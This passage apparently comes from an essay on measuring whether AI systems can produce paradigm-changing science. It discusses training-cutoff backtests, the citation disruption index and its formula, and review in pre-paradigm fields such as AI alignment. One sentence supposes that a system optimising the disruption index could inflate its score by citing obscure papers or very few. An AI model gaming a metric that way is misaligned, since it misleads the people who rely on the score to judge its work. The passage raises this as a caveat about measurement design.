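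If later work refuted a question's premise, that is a rough sign that the question touched on an assumption about to fail. This happened to 2 of the first system's 200 questions, both at the 2010 cutoff, and GPT-4.1's training data already covered what came next. Another system built its questions from pairs of abstracts that were in tension. Later work refuted the premises of some of its questions at every cutoff, including 10 percent of the questions from a period after the model's training had ended.

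This suggests that looking for conflicts in the literature finds weak assumptions better than asking a model directly. But there were only three to six refuted premises per cutoff, and a question can also have a false premise because it is badly posed. Astronomers would have to judge whether any of these questions was a good one at the time. A conflict resolved in early 2024 may also have reached the model in training and influenced the wording, a limitation noted in the study.

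Other backtests are further from measuring paradigm change. *Hakken* (2026) ranks possible connections between scientific concepts using literature up to 1990, 2000, 2010 or 2020. It can reward a system for predicting which connections scientists will make next, but its rankings don't include theories that replace the concepts themselves.

*InquiTree* (2026) tests research agents on papers published before and after their models' training ended. The agents did worse on the later papers, and the study concludes that they can't yet advance the frontier of science on their own. The drop is good evidence that memory inflates scores on older papers, but weaker evidence about originality, because a paper published after the cutoff may be ordinary and the full test used only 30 papers.

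### Citation measures of disruption

Another approach is to look at how a paper changes what later researchers cite. If a paper replaces earlier work, people should cite it without citing the work it was built on. The *disruption index* expresses this as:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and its references, and C the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

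Park, Leahey and Funk used the index in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), counting citations over five years. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, as we would hope. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham introduced a method that chemists and physicists now routinely use to calculate the properties of materials, but it scores −0.22 because people kept citing the earlier theory alongside it. A negative score therefore doesn't show that a paper left its field unchanged.

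The index also depends on the reference list. A paper with no recorded references gets the top score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and C must be 0. A system that learned to maximise the index could raise its score by citing obscure papers, or very few.

The main obstacle to judging AI-generated work is time. Five-year scores for papers from 2026 will not be available until 2031, and even five years is too short for papers that are recognized late. Researchers should record now which published ideas came from a model, since they won't be able to reconstruct this later from the papers alone.

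### Fields without an agreed paradigm

In Kuhn's account, normal science requires a paradigm. Before a field has one, researchers disagree about which problems are fundamental and what a solution would look like. Many people who work on AI alignment think their field is still at this stage. For example, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most research plans don't engage with the central difficulties.

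Average ratings are especially hard to interpret in such a field. Suppose that half the reviewers of an alignment proposal think it addresses the main problem and give it a 9, and half think the problem is an illusion and give it a 2. The average is 5.5, the same as for a routine proposal that everyone scores 5 or 6. More reviews would not remove the disagreement in the first case, because it isn't noise. A study should therefore recruit reviewers from several schools of thought and report each group's scores separately.

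Automatic scoring has a similar limitation, because whoever chooses the score has already defined the problem. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did well on ten failures that people had already defined and learned to measure. If the serious risks are also ones that people can define and measure, agents that solve problems given to them could contribute a great deal without paradigm-level originality. That possibility is worth taking seriously, since many engineering fields have made dangerous technology safer through a series of small improvements.

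If Soares is right, the important failures will appear only in more capable systems, and no current score measures them. Someone would then have to find a better way to describe the problem before agents could work on it. Improving today's scores is little evidence of whether an agent could do this. The mathematical results are also little evidence, because alignment researchers have no equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts agree on how to state even though no one has proved it.

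Training cutoff tests are also difficult to apply here because they need a past breakthrough that nearly everyone accepts. In a more practical test, both researchers and models would propose new problems or definitions instead of new methods. Reviewers from different schools of thought would rate the proposals without knowing their sources, and the team would then publish them all anonymously. Two or three years later, the team would check which proposals other people had taken up and whether they had led to results that more than one school accepts. The test would be slow, and uptake can reflect fashion as well as merit. But it would measure whether an idea changed what people work on, which a rating at the proposal stage can't do.
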